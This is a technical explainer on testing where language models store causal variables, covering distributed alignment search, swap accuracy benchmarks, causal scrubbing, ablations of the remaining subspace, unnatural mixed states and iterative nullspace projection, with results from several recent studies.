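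If there are several variables, each has its own block. The coordinates outside every block form the *unaligned subspace*, which keeps its base value in every swap. This subspace is the remainder, and training determines its size. The paper's loss is just the cross-entropy, with no penalty for large blocks, so the blocks may be larger than necessary.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters that was new at the time. The prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if an amount lay between two prices, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and it was right 85% of the time. They compared four causal models, each of which would solve the task perfectly. The best IIAs were:

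- 90% for a model with one variable, whether the amount is above the lower price
- 86% for a model with two variables, one for each price limit
- 72% for a model that stores the whole price range as one variable
- 70% for a model that stores the midpoint of the range

Random rotations scored about 50% for the first two models and about 60% for the others, so the gap between the good and bad hypotheses is wider relative to these baselines than in the raw scores. The 90% is higher than Alpaca's own accuracy, which can happen because a swap sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one.

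The directions also worked on prompts that differed from those in training. Directions trained with a range of $5.49 to $8.49 scored 95% with a range of $2.51 to $5.51. The IIA was 83% when irrelevant text preceded the instruction, and also when "True" and "False" replaced "Yes" and "No". These results are better evidence than the original scores because of what happened when Wu and colleagues ran the same search on a network with random weights. The IIA reached 69% at some positions, slightly more than always giving the most common answer would score, but fell to 0% in every transfer test.

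### Methods that do not train on the swap

Distributed alignment search (DAS) chooses directions in the residual stream by how the model's output changes when the activation along them is replaced with its value from another input. Other methods choose directions by how activations vary across inputs, so researchers still have to test what a swap does.

The simplest method is the *difference of means*, the average state when the variable is 1 minus the average state when it is 0. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) computes such directions from 72 examples that contain a concept and 72 that don't. This needs no gradient descent, but the direction includes everything that differs between the two groups. In the earlier example where the score is $a + 0.1b$, suppose $b$ always equals $5a$. The difference of means is then (2, 10), which points mostly along $b$, although $a$ contributes two thirds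 of the score.

A linear probe has a similar weakness, because it could read $b$ alone, and swapping $b$ never changes the answer. Dalton trained probes to read carries in a real model and found something like this. Moving states along the probe's direction to the average position for the opposite carry made the predicted answer no more likely than moving them the same distance along random perpendicular directions.

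Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which states vary most, which may have little to do with the task. Sparse autoencoders learn a large dictionary of features and approximate each state as a sum of a few of them. Neither method uses the causal model to find its directions, so the experimenter has to work out afterwards which components or features, if any, correspond to the variable.

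An advantage of all these methods over DAS is that they can't pick a direction just because swapping it produces the desired answer, so it is more surprising when one of their directions passes a swap test.

### Comparing the methods

A swap can change other answers as well as the intended one. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark for measuring this, built from facts about cities, Nobel laureates and three other types of entity. Suppose the base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source is a sentence about Tokyo. Swapping the part meant to encode the continent should change the answer to "Asia". If the base prompt is "People in Paris speak", the same swap should leave the answer as "French".

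The benchmark's overall score is the average of two rates. *Cause* is how often a swap changes the intended attribute correctly, and *Iso* is how often it leaves the other attributes unchanged. Copying the whole state can't score much above 50%, because it changes every attribute at once.

In tests on Llama 2 7B with entities the methods hadn't seen in training, copying the whole state scored 40.5%, PCA 39.5%, dictionary features and a probe-based method both about 49%, and DAS 56.5%. Ordinary DAS trains only on swaps that should change the answer to a question about the chosen attribute. Whichever attribute of a city it trained on, swaps along the directions it found also changed the continent and the time zone. Huang and colleagues therefore also trained it on swaps that should leave the answer unchanged. This version, multi-task DAS, scored 60.1% on new entities. On new prompt wordings,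 it scored 65.6%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary DAS.

None of the five supervised methods could separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. Since the methods have different training objectives, the cause may be the model rather than a flaw in any one method.

MIB, the 2025 benchmark from Mueller and colleagues, extends the comparison to more tasks and models. It includes only inputs that the model answers correctly. To give PCA, dictionary features and raw coordinates a fair chance, it trains a mask that selects the most useful ones by their effect in swaps. These are the IIAs at each method's best layer in Llama-3.1 8B, in percent:

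| Method | Answer position | Continent | Country | Language | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 91 | 83 | 64 | 70 | 65 |
| Mask on raw coordinates | 73 | 80 | 59 | 64 | 58 |
| Mask on principal components | 74 | 74 | 54 | 57 | 56 |
| Mask on dictionary features | 65 | 72 | 57 | 57 | 55 |
| Whole state | 68 | 62 | 53 | 57 | 45 |

The variable "answer position" records which of the four options in a multiple-choice question is correct. DAS comes first in every column, as expected, because it is the only method that learns its directions from the causal model. More surprisingly, dictionary features do no better overall than raw coordinates. For the carry, even DAS gives weak results, and every method is at chance in Gemma-2 2B.

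These scores depend heavily on the choice of variable. When the variable in the multiple-choice task is the answer itself, copying the whole state reaches 100% in Llama. This shows where the answer is, but it doesn't separate the relevant part of the state from the rest.

Later entries improved on some of the DAS results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports two extensions of DAS that add a non-linear step. The better one raised the scores in Llama to 89% for continent and 79% each for country and language, but the score for the carry stayed at 65%. Arad and colleagues warn that a method this flexible might learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model.

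*From Directions to Regions* divides the space of states into regions, each with a centre and a few directions of its own. The method learns the regions and directions without a causal model, then selects the useful ones with a mask. It slightly outperformed DAS on continents in both Gemma and Llama, but on the multiple-choice task in Llama it reached 70.5%, compared with 91.7% for DAS. In Gemma, the centres alone were enough for facts about cities, but using only the centres on multiple choice cut the score from 80% to 39%. The variable in that task therefore depends on smaller differences within a region.

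A November 2026 result shows why an IIA needs a baseline. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* tested its method on another MIB task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". For the position of the repeated name, the new method scored 80.1% and DAS 79.0%. But copying whole vectors at the same attention heads scored 77.2%, so isolating a subspace added little. Leaving the activations unchanged scored 33.3%. For the other variable, the identity of the repeated name, leaving them unchanged scored 100%, because changing that variable isn't supposed to change the answer. Accuracy therefore can't show whether a method has found that variable, so MIB instead measures the error in the model's scores for the two names.

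### How small the parts are

Researchers have reported parts ranging from one direction to half of the state. In BERT, Geiger and colleagues got an IIA of 100% using 256 of the 768 dimensions for each of two variables, or two thirds of the state in total. With 64 dimensions each, the IIA was still 96%. In Alpaca, the successful searches used 5 to 10% of the space per variable, or roughly 200 to 400 dimensions for a yes-or-no fact. On RAVEL, multi-task DAS did well with about 4% of the dimensions.

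If the experimenter chooses $k$ and the swaps work, $k$ directions are enough, but fewer might have worked too, so these figures don't estimate how many directions a variable takes up. On RAVEL, larger parts generally raised Cause and lowered Iso, so the best size also depends on how much we mind side effects.

Some variables need only one direction. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) trained one-dimensional parts for three grammatical constructions, using 15 languages and four models. One construction is subject-verb agreement. If the base begins "The man near the cabinet" and the source begins "The men near the cabinet", the swap should make "are" more likely and "is" less likely.

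Directions trained in one language also worked in others, and worked better when the languages had similar grammar. They had much less effect on unrelated constructions and on sentences where arbitrary words replaced the verb forms, so the directions don't simply promote particular words. Boguraev and colleagues score the swaps by how far the odds move from the base's word to the source's word. The odds can move a lot without changing the model's top prediction, so these results are not comparable with an IIA.

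Dalton's November 2026 carry study had the opposite outcome. The study had Olmo-3-7B add four-digit numbers and write out its working. Dalton ran Boundless DAS on 1,024 pairs of problems, tried four layers and two positions, and used another 256 pairs to choose the best result. The chosen parts had 2,137 of 4,096 dimensions in the earlier checkpoint and 2,102 in the final model. The swaps succeeded on at most one new pair in eight, even though they covered about half the state. In the earlier checkpoint, more than a third of the swaps also changed digits that should have stayed the same.

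Most of the swaps in the carry study failed, so the search did not find the carry. The size of the region, 2,100 dimensions, is therefore weak evidence of how many dimensions a carry takes up in the model. The swaps in the two studies also had to do very different things, so the results don't show that grammar is simple and arithmetic complicated. In the grammar study, the two sentences are nearly identical, and the predicted word is the one the source run would produce anyway. In the carry study, the swap had to change one digit of the base answer and leave the others alone.

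Writing out the working may have made the swap even harder. Changing one state may not be enough, because the model can still attend to earlier text that may state the original carry. Dalton found that blocking attention to statements about carries affected the final model's later output more than blocking attention to random statements did.

### What a high IIA establishes

If IIA is well above what random directions achieve and holds up on new inputs, copying the part at this site changes the answer as the causal model predicts. This is good evidence that the part can control the answer, and much better evidence than a probe provides. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) goes a little too far in taking a high IIA to mean that the network faithfully implements the causal hypothesis.

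A high IIA doesn't show that the causal model is the only one that fits. In BERT, a causal model based on the relation between two words scored 100%, and one based on the two words separately scored almost as high. Wu and colleagues say that even a perfect IIA may identify only one of several correct causal structures. They add that a low IIA doesn't prove the structure is missing, partly because the experimenter may not have thought of the right causal model. In *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), DAS often scored higher than copying the whole state at the same site, which is a reason to be careful about how the part it finds achieves its effect.

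An average can also hide a pattern in the failures. An IIA of 80% might mean that swaps fail at random, or that they always fail for one type of input. *Bucketing the Good Apples* looks for such patterns by linking two inputs whenever swaps between them work in both directions. The causal model fits well within groups of densely linked inputs, but not on the inputs left over.

Training never tests the remainder directly, because the remainder keeps its base value in every swap. When Boundless DAS moves a coordinate out of the part, this shows at most that the swap works without copying that coordinate. The network may still use it. In Alpaca, two variables each take up 5 to 10% of the state, leaving 80 to 90% unaligned, and neither training nor the IIA measurement replaced this unaligned portion with values from another input.

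## Swapping, removing and searching the remainder

Testing the remainder means doing the opposite of swapping the part. The experimenter keeps the part as the base run computed it, changes everything else in the state, and checks whether the output stays the same. If the columns of $U$ span the part, the new state is

$$h' = UU^\top h_b + (I - UU^\top)\,r$$

where $r$ is the state that supplies the new remainder. It can come from one other input, from many random inputs, or from an average. Another option is to search the remainder for the directions whose removal does the most damage.

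These choices support claims of different strength. A remainder is swap-invariant if replacing it with its value from any other studied input leaves the output unchanged, and inert if the same holds for any replacement value at all.

| New remainder | If the output never changes | If the output changes |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from one other input | No effect for that pair of inputs | Neither swap-invariant nor inert |
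| Taken from many random inputs | Swap-invariant, up to a small rate of failure | Neither swap-invariant nor inert |
| Fixed at an average | The part is enough with this one remainder | Not inert, but perhaps swap-invariant |
| Stripped of its most damaging directions | Inert, as far as the search could tell | Not inert, but perhaps swap-invariant |

None of these tests can show that the remainder is uninformative. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), Jiang found that even after an experimenter deletes the direction a probe reads, a newly fitted probe can recover the same information from what is left.

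### Swapping in another input's remainder

If $r$ is the source state $h_s$, then $h'$ is the vector we would get by copying the base's part into the source run. So at a single layer and position, swapping the remainder and swapping the part produce the same mixed states. The two swaps differ at the other token positions, which keep the values of whichever run we put the mixed state into.

Replacing the remainder at only one position can make the test too easy. Suppose we replace it at the last token of "The sum of 27 and 64 is" and the network still answers 91. The remainder may not matter, or later layers may have attended to the digits and recomputed the sum. Replacing the remainder at every position rules out the second explanation.

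The choice of source inputs matters too. Suppose a network answers "yes" when the score $a + 0.3b$ is positive, where $a$ is 1 or −1 equally often and $b$ equals $5a$ on every input. If we assign $a$ to the part and $b$ to the remainder, the remainder contains a scaled copy of the variable. The copy has more influence on the score than the original, because $0.3b = 1.5a$.

With $a = 1$, the normal score is 2.5. If we take $b$ from another input with $a = 1$, nothing changes. If we fix $b$ at its average, which is 0, the score falls to 1 and the answer is still "yes". But if we take $b$ from an input with $a = -1$, the score falls to −0.5 and the answer becomes "no". Swapping therefore reveals the copy only when the source input has a different value of the variable. However, such a swap puts the network in a state that no input produces, $a = 1$ with $b = -5$.

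### Resampling and causal scrubbing

The systematic use of random replacements dates from December 2022, when Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Causal Scrubbing*. *Causal Scrubbing* treats an explanation of a network as a claim about which activations we can resample without changing the network's behaviour. Resampling an activation means replacing it with its value on another input, drawn at random from those the explanation allows.

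Suppose the hypothesis is that, in addition problems, one part holds the carry, the tens sum and the last digit, and that nothing else matters. The base input is 27 + 64. We can replace the remainder with one from any other addition, such as 40 + 12. We can also replace the part with one from an addition that has the same carry, tens sum and last digit, such as 35 + 56. If the hypothesis is right, the network still answers 91.

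Redwood Research tried the method on a small language model that continues repeated patterns and on a model that checks whether brackets balance. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues present it as a way to evaluate hypotheses about the information at every part of a model and how the model combines it, so it isn't limited to subspaces.

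Random resampling can support swap-invariance only by bounding how often it fails. If 1,000 independent random swaps leave the answer unchanged, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such swaps would change it. This bound doesn't apply to inputs from outside the set we drew from. If 2% of remainders always reverse the answer, the remainder clearly matters, even though accuracy is still 98%.

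### Replacing the remainder with its average

An average remainder is the same for every input, so it carries no information about the input. The same is true of zero, but zero can be much further from the remainder's normal values. Suppose a network computes $a + 0.1(b - 15)$ and $b$ normally lies between 10 and 20. Swapping $b$ between inputs never changes the sign of the score, and neither does fixing $b$ at 15. Setting $b$ to zero subtracts 1.5 from $a$, which makes every score negative, so the answer is always "no".

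*Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) describes an ablation that avoids this shift. The experimenters fix the coordinates within a subspace at their averages and leave the perpendicular directions unchanged. They then measure the damage with the decoder they had already fitted. For comparison, they do the same to random subspaces of the same dimension, because removing any large subspace may do some harm.

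This control also works for remainders. If keeping two chosen directions and fixing everything else at its average preserves a behaviour, the natural comparison is to keep two random directions instead.

### A two-dimensional part that is enough for logic

Kean and Boix-Adsera look for a *minimal viable subspace*, the smallest part of the residual stream that is enough for the model to perform the task. In every training step, they project each token's state at one layer onto the subspace, set the remainder to its average, and run the later layers. They compute the average over all token positions in a neutral set of texts that appears in none of their tasks.

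They train $U$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(U) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\text{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\;\|\;p_U(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here $p$ is the intact model's distribution over the next token at the end of prompt $x$, and $p_U$ is the distribution after the projection. The KL divergence is zero if the two are identical and grows as the altered model gives less probability to tokens that are likely under the intact model. The method doesn't need a causal model or correct answers, so it preserves the model's mistakes too. Kean and Boix-Adsera repeated the search at 15 depths in each of two open models, with subspaces of different ranks.

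Each test item gives a rule, a fact and a conclusion, and the model has to answer 1 if the conclusion follows and 2 if it doesn't. With the rule "if A then B", there are four forms of argument:

- A is true, so B is true (valid)
- A is false, so B is false (invalid)
- B is true, so A is true (invalid)
- B is false, so A is false (valid)

The full set has 10,720 items in 14 sentence templates. Half of the rules have a negated second clause, so the presence of a negation doesn't indicate the answer. Training used 11 of the templates. There are three test sets of 256 items each. One has new content in the training templates, one uses templates that were not in training, and one uses made-up words. The new templates express the rule in other ways, for example as one set being a subset of another.

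This search produced the two-dimensional subspace at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B. At layer 21 of Gemma-4-12B, one of 3,840 dimensions was enough. Averaged over both models, accuracy on the three test sets was 0.99, 0.97 and 0.97 without intervention, and 0.99, 0.96 and 0.96 when only the part was kept. When only the part was frozen, accuracy fell to chance (0.51, 0.50 and 0.51).

The control tasks, such as word recall, factual questions and one-digit multiplication, showed the opposite pattern. Keeping only the part reduced performance to chance or below, while freezing only the part hardly affected performance. Freezing the part also left the model's predictions on ordinary text close to normal.

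The control results are not very surprising, because almost any task should fail when 4,094 of 4,096 dimensions are frozen at every token, and most tasks should survive the loss of two. The logic results are more informative, because logic survived the first intervention and failed under the second. However, both interventions affected accuracy on PrOntoQA, a related test with chains of up to three deductions about invented categories, so longer reasoning seems to need both the part and the remainder.

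Because the projection applies at every position, later layers can't recover the missing information from earlier tokens. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these layers need nothing else from the prompt to judge the arguments. It doesn't show that the remainder can be swapped between prompts without effect, because a remainder from another prompt might interfere in a way that the average doesn't.

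Training with a frozen remainder might also find directions that work only when everything else is frozen. The reverse ablation makes this unlikely, because the model failed when only those directions were removed.

The ranks are upper bounds, since the search may miss a smaller subspace. In Qwen, one coordinate accounts for 99.98% of the variance from layer 6 onwards, and at layers 6 to 14 the search often got stuck at a KL of about 0.69 (ln 2), the value for a model that guesses between two answers when the intact model is certain. Forcing the subspace at layer 6 to include this coordinate and one other large one reduced the KL from about 0.67 to 0.0034, so the rank had been large enough and the optimisation had failed.

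### Where the reasoning happens

Kean and Boix-Adsera conclude that the models have "core machinery for logic". But the intervention at layer 22 leaves the earlier layers untouched, and those layers can use every dimension to compute whether an argument is valid. The later layers then need only one bit, which a single direction can carry. A small subspace that preserves accuracy may therefore show where the model stores the result, but not where or how it computed it.

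Other results in the study support this reading. Linear probes could decode validity almost perfectly by layer 21 in Qwen and layer 24 in Gemma, close to the layers where one or two dimensions were enough. At earlier layers, more dimensions were generally needed. If a small subspace did the reasoning, we might expect it to be sufficient before the verdict was available.

In the last layer the study tested, the subspace seems to carry only the format of the answer. Freezing it in Qwen reduced accuracy on two-choice factual questions to 0% when the options were labelled 1 and 2, but had no effect when they were labelled A and B. The intact model does almost equally well with either format. In Gemma the contrast was weaker, and accuracy fell somewhat in every format.

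Freezing the part at layer 22 did not impair answers to factual questions that also used 1 and 2, so the answer format can't explain the result at that layer. The part therefore holds something specific to these arguments that the model has not yet turned into an answer label.

The rank-2 subspace may still carry more than a finished verdict. "Rank 2" means two numbers per token, so a prompt of 80 tokens sends 160 numbers to the later layers, which could combine them. Even a single number can carry an unfinished computation. Validity depends on two yes-or-no questions: whether the fact is about B instead of A, and whether it is a denial. An argument is valid if the number of yeses is 0 or 2, and invalid if it is 1. A direction that held this count would be enough for the task, but later layers would still have to work out which counts correspond to valid arguments.

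We could test whether the coordinate holds a count or a finished verdict by setting it halfway between its values for the two valid forms. The model would then answer "invalid" if the coordinate held a count, but still answer "valid" if it held a verdict. Plots of the two-dimensional subspaces suggest that the models may differ in this respect, since Qwen's states separate by validity, while Gemma's cluster by form of argument.

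### Searching for the most damaging directions

Swaps and averages try only some of the values that a remainder could have. A stricter test is to look for trouble, by training a matrix $V$ of perpendicular unit vectors inside the remainder so that removing them raises the network's loss as much as possible:

$$\max_{V}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\text{loss}\big(h - \gamma VV^\top h\big)\right] \quad \text{with } V^\top U = 0$$

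The number $\gamma$ sets how much of the component to subtract. With $\gamma = 1$ the component becomes zero, and with $\gamma = 2$ it changes sign.

In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) ran a search of this kind on small transformers they had trained. In one experiment, the model receives rolls of a biased die and must infer the bias to predict the next roll. Each bias is a task. Three biases generated 90% of the training sequences, and a pool of others generated the rest. For each of the three frequent tasks, a *task vector* is the model's average state on that task minus its overall average. Together, the three vectors span the part of the residual stream being separated from the rest.

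On the frequent tasks, removing the part erased more than 200% of the benefit that the model normally gets from earlier rolls, which means the model did worse than if it had ignored them. On new tasks, where the dice had new biases, removing the part erased only 12% of the benefit, so something in the remainder must have produced most of the benefit there.

Yan and colleagues trained the search on held-out data from the rare tasks and tested the directions it found on new tasks. They repeated the procedure in two further experiments, one with linear regression and one with Markov chains, where each symbol depends on the one before it. Removing the directions erased 85 to 100% of the benefit of context on new tasks, but only 2 to 4% on frequent ones. The directions encoded running statistics of the sequence, such as how often each face of the die had come up.

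Random directions of the same rank did only 2 to 3% damage, so an experimenter who had tried nothing else might have called the whole remainder irrelevant. Random tests are generally weak in this way because a random direction usually overlaps very little with any particular direction that matters. In a space of $n$ dimensions, the squared cosine between a random direction and any given direction averages $1/n$. The die model has 128 dimensions, so if one direction in the remainder matters, removing a random direction will usually remove less than 1% of the important direction's squared length.

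The result doesn't show that the remainder is inert for the frequent tasks. The search targeted damage to rare tasks, and the small effect on frequent ones was a side measurement. A worst-case test for the frequent tasks would have to maximise the loss on them. The experimenters also used $\gamma > 1$, which reverses a component instead of removing it, so some of the damage may come from states the model doesn't normally reach. A search that finds nothing may also have failed, as the first searches in Qwen did.

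### Remainders that still matter

A part can have the expected effects even when the remainder also matters a great deal. Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Fisher-IRG*, swapped both the part and the remainder. They were looking for directions along which a model's output is sensitive to meaning but not to wording, so they collected paraphrases of each sentence and versions with a changed meaning. In one changed version, a doctor who prescribes antibiotics becomes a nurse who prescribes pain medication.

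Their method uses the *Fisher information matrix* $F$, which measures how much a small change $\delta$ in the state changes the output distribution:

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F \delta$$

They average $F$ over the sentences with a changed meaning to get $F_{\text{sc}}$ and over the paraphrases to get $F_{\text{sp}}$. They then choose the directions $v$ with the largest values of

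$$\frac{v^\top F_{\text{sc}}\, v}{v^\top (F_{\text{sp}} + \epsilon I)\, v}$$

where the small number $\epsilon$ keeps the denominator above zero. The part consists of the 16 best directions.

At layer 10 of seven language models, Tanvir and Zhong copied either the part or the remainder of the residual stream from another sentence. Copying the part from a paraphrase changed the output by a KL divergence of 0.003 on average. Copying it from a sentence with a different meaning changed the output by 3.790, and copying the remainder from such a sentence changed it by 2.040. The part had the larger effect in all 21 combinations of model and sentence group, although in one of them the difference was only 0.010.

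These numbers support the claim that the effect of meaning is concentrated in the 16-dimensional part, but they also show that the remainder is clearly relevant. A KL of 2.04 means that the tokens the original model would produce become about eight times less likely, on a geometric average. Some of this drop may be a general effect of replacing thousands of coordinates at once. Copying the remainder from a paraphrase would show how much.

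Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found a leftover subspace that mattered equally to two tasks. They trained recurrent networks, which update a single state over time, to watch noisy evidence about motion and colour. A cue tells the network which of the two to report. A learned linear map then divides the state into a motion subspace, a colour subspace and whatever is left. These are the average accuracies after setting each subspace to zero at every time step:

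| Subspace set to zero | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| Motion | 51% | 84% |
| Colour | 85% | 56% |
| Leftover | 72% | 72% |

The motion and colour subspaces work almost exactly as labelled. Random maps with the same amount of stretching and maps trained on shuffled answers produced almost no separation between motion and colour. But removing the leftover subspace lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points on both tasks, or 40% of the networks' advantage over guessing.

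Saha and colleagues conclude that the leftover subspace holds information that is shared or redundant. This could include the cue, which both tasks need. Alternatively, zeroing most of a 256-dimensional state may disturb the network regardless of what those dimensions hold. Swapping the leftover subspace between trials with the same cue would help distinguish these explanations.

The leftover can also contain information that nobody trained the map to find. In an image model, Saha and colleagues trained a map to separate a picture's content from its category. The leftover subspace was the best of the three for finding pictures in the same artistic style.

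### States that the network never produces

Many of these experiments combine a part and a remainder that never occur together. Grant and colleagues show that this is hard to avoid. Suppose the natural states of one class fill a disc of radius $r$ around a centre $c$. The states $c + (r, 0)$ and $c + (0, r)$ both lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives $c + (r, r)$, whose distance from the centre is

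$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41r$$

The mixed state is well outside the disc, even though both of its coordinates are perfectly normal.

The same problem arises for almost any shape. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates always gives another natural state only if every combination of individually possible values is itself possible. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes have this property. The argument also applies to swapping whole blocks of coordinates, such as a part and the remainder. Every value of the part must then be able to occur with every value of the remainder, which fails if the two are linked in any strict way.

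The factor of $\sqrt{2}$ is a worst case. If states are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, a mixture of two of them has the same average squared distance from the centre as the originals. But the worst-case distance grows to $r\sqrt{m}$ when $m$ coordinates come from $m$ different inputs, so resampling many pieces independently is riskier than taking the whole remainder from one input.

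To see whether this happens in practice, Grant and colleagues compared natural states with states altered by three methods: adding a difference of means, rebuilding states with a sparse autoencoder, and swapping subspaces with Boundless DAS. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct for the first two, and repeated the price-range experiment of Wu and colleagues for the third. They measured the *earth mover's distance*, the average distance points have to travel to turn one cloud of points into another. For all three methods, the distance between natural and altered states was larger than the distance between two sets of natural states. They stress that this doesn't make the methods invalid.

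Whether an unnatural state is a problem depends on the claim being tested. A change that lies in the behavioural null-space can't affect the output. If the claim is that the remainder is inert, we should try unnatural values, and any change in the output refutes it. A changed output is ambiguous when the claim is about how the network normally works, because the new state may have triggered a computation that no input triggers.

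One of Grant and colleagues' toy networks shows how this can happen. It has three hidden units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive:

$$u_1 = \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5)$$
$$u_3 = \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The network answers "A" if their sum is positive and "B" otherwise. The natural A states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the natural B states are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). None of these states activates $u_3$.

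The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the answer changes to "A", as intended. But $u_1$ and $u_2$ are both zero, and the change comes entirely from $u_3$, which plays no role in the network's normal behaviour.

Fixing a state at an average can also change the answer, even when the average comes only from inputs with the same answer. The average of the two natural A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units are zero and the network answers "B". So if a behaviour fails when we freeze the remainder at its average, we can't conclude that it needs information from the remainder.

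Grant and colleagues suggest a practical check. We find the natural states closest to the altered one, fit a flat surface through them with principal component analysis, and measure the vector from the surface to the altered state. We then add this vector to many natural states and see whether the output changes. If it doesn't, the altered state's departure from the surface is probably harmless, although the check can miss effects that appear only in contexts we didn't try.

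### Training the swaps to look natural

The other remedy that Grant and colleagues propose is to change how we train the part. After a successful swap, the mixed state should have known values for all the variables in the causal model. We can find natural inputs with those values and average their states, which gives a target called a *counterfactual latent vector*, $h_{CL}$. An additional loss then rewards mixed states $\hat h$ that are close to it:

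$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \hat h - h_{CL} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{CL})$$

The total loss is $\epsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{CL}$ plus the usual loss for matching the causal model's answers, where $\epsilon$ now weights the new term. In the price-range experiment, small values of $\epsilon$ brought the mixed states closer to natural ones without lowering the IIA. So at least some of the original departure from natural states was unnecessary, since different directions could keep the IIA as high with more natural states.

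A second version of the loss compares only the parts that hold causal variables. Grant and colleagues tested it on artificial states with two meaningful dimensions and 16 dimensions of noise. Along the meaningful dimensions, the earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 with the usual loss to 0.007 with the new loss alone, and the IIA was above 99% with both. The new loss also gave better results on classes left out of training. Across 30 training runs, differences in distance accounted for 73% of the variance in performance on such classes.

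This version helps little with the remainder, because it doesn't penalize unnatural combinations of a part and a remainder. Both versions also use an average as the target, and in the toy network above, the average of two natural A states produces the answer "B". Grant and colleagues say that smaller departures reduce the risk of triggering unused computations but don't eliminate it.

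## Removing the part, and copies that survive in the remainder

Swapping the part can show that it controls the answer, and freezing the remainder can show that the part is enough, but neither shows that the network needs the part. A *necessity test* deletes the part and measures how much worse the network does. Kean and Boix-Adsera ran one by freezing the two logic dimensions, and accuracy fell to chance.

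Deleting the part often doesn't remove the variable from the state. When the variable remains, we can't infer from a large drop in accuracy that the network needs it, or from unchanged accuracy that it doesn't.

### A variable stored twice

Jiang illustrates the problem using a state of two numbers. Suppose the network stores a variable $y$, which is 1 or −1, in both numbers, so $h = (y, y)$. A probe reads $y$ from the first coordinate, and the experimenter sets that coordinate to zero, which leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read $y$ from the second coordinate without error.

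The damage to the network depends on which coordinate its later layers read. If they read the first, accuracy falls to chance even though $y$ is still in the state. If they read the second, accuracy doesn't change, even though the network depends entirely on $y$. The drop in accuracy measures how much the network relied on the deleted coordinate, not whether it could work without $y$. There is therefore more than one possible explanation for why deleting the two directions that controlled a carry in Llama did no harm.

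### Refitting the probe

A simple check is to fit a new probe after the deletion. If it still recovers the variable, the deletion did not remove it. Jiang ran this check on small four-layer networks with 128-dimensional states, trained on three tasks:

- *Parity*: whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even
- *Permutations*: the combined effect of a series of rearrangements of three objects
- *Brackets*: how many brackets are currently open

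The networks were a transformer, two versions of Mamba (an architecture that updates a running state instead of using attention) and two older recurrent designs. Each design was trained four times on each task, for a total of 60 runs.

Deleting the probe's direction hardly ever removed the variable. In the first layer of the transformer trained on brackets, probe accuracy stayed at 1.000 after the direction was deleted and the probe refitted. In the last layer of Mamba trained on parity, it went from 0.987 to 0.988. In 58 of the 60 runs, the refitted probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's.

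This is less strange than it sounds. Suppose the average states for the two values of a variable are $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and the probe's direction is the unit vector $w$. After we delete $w$, the averages still differ, because

$$\mu' = \mu - (w^\top \mu)\,w$$

is zero only if $w$ points exactly along $\mu$. Probes usually don't, because they also try to avoid noisy directions.

Deleting one direction removed close to a third of the networks' accuracy on brackets, but at most 4.9% on parity and permutations. The small loss on parity can't mean that the networks barely use the parity they have computed, because that parity is the answer they have to give.

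Deleting a direction can also fail as a test because the state hardly varies along it. Probes usually work on coordinates rescaled to equal variance, and converting the direction back to the original coordinates gives extra weight to those that barely change. In a larger, pretrained Mamba, the state varied no more along the parity probe's direction than along a random one, and deleting the probe's direction lowered accuracy by 0.02%. The deletion barely changed the state, so the result is almost no evidence about what the model depends on.

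### Deleting until no probe works

*Iterative nullspace projection* keeps deleting directions until the variable is no longer readable:

1. Fit a linear probe for the variable.
2. Project its direction out of all the states.
3. Fit a new probe on what is left, and delete its direction too.
4. Repeat until no linear probe beats chance or the budget of directions runs out.
5. Delete all the collected directions from the running network, and measure its accuracy.

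Amnesic probing has used this procedure since 2021. Jiang adds the refit check and a comparison with a *matched random subspace*, one of the same dimension, which matters a great deal here because the procedure may delete 100 of 128 dimensions. Jiang reports each loss as a share of the network's advantage over guessing:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{accuracy after deletion}}{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{chance}}$$

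On parity and permutations, nine of the ten combinations of task and design lost between 0.78 and 0.98 of their advantage, while removing matched random subspaces reduced it by at most 0.04. So these networks depend on the information the probes read, and the small losses from deleting one direction were misleading.

Jiang repeated the test on two pretrained models, Pythia-160M (a transformer) and Mamba-130M, after fine-tuning them on the tasks. The budget was 256 of their 768 dimensions:

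| Task and model | Probe before | Probe after | Loss | Loss, random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Pythia | 98.1% | 53.8% | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Parity, Mamba | 98.0% | 63.5% | 0.89 | 0.01 |
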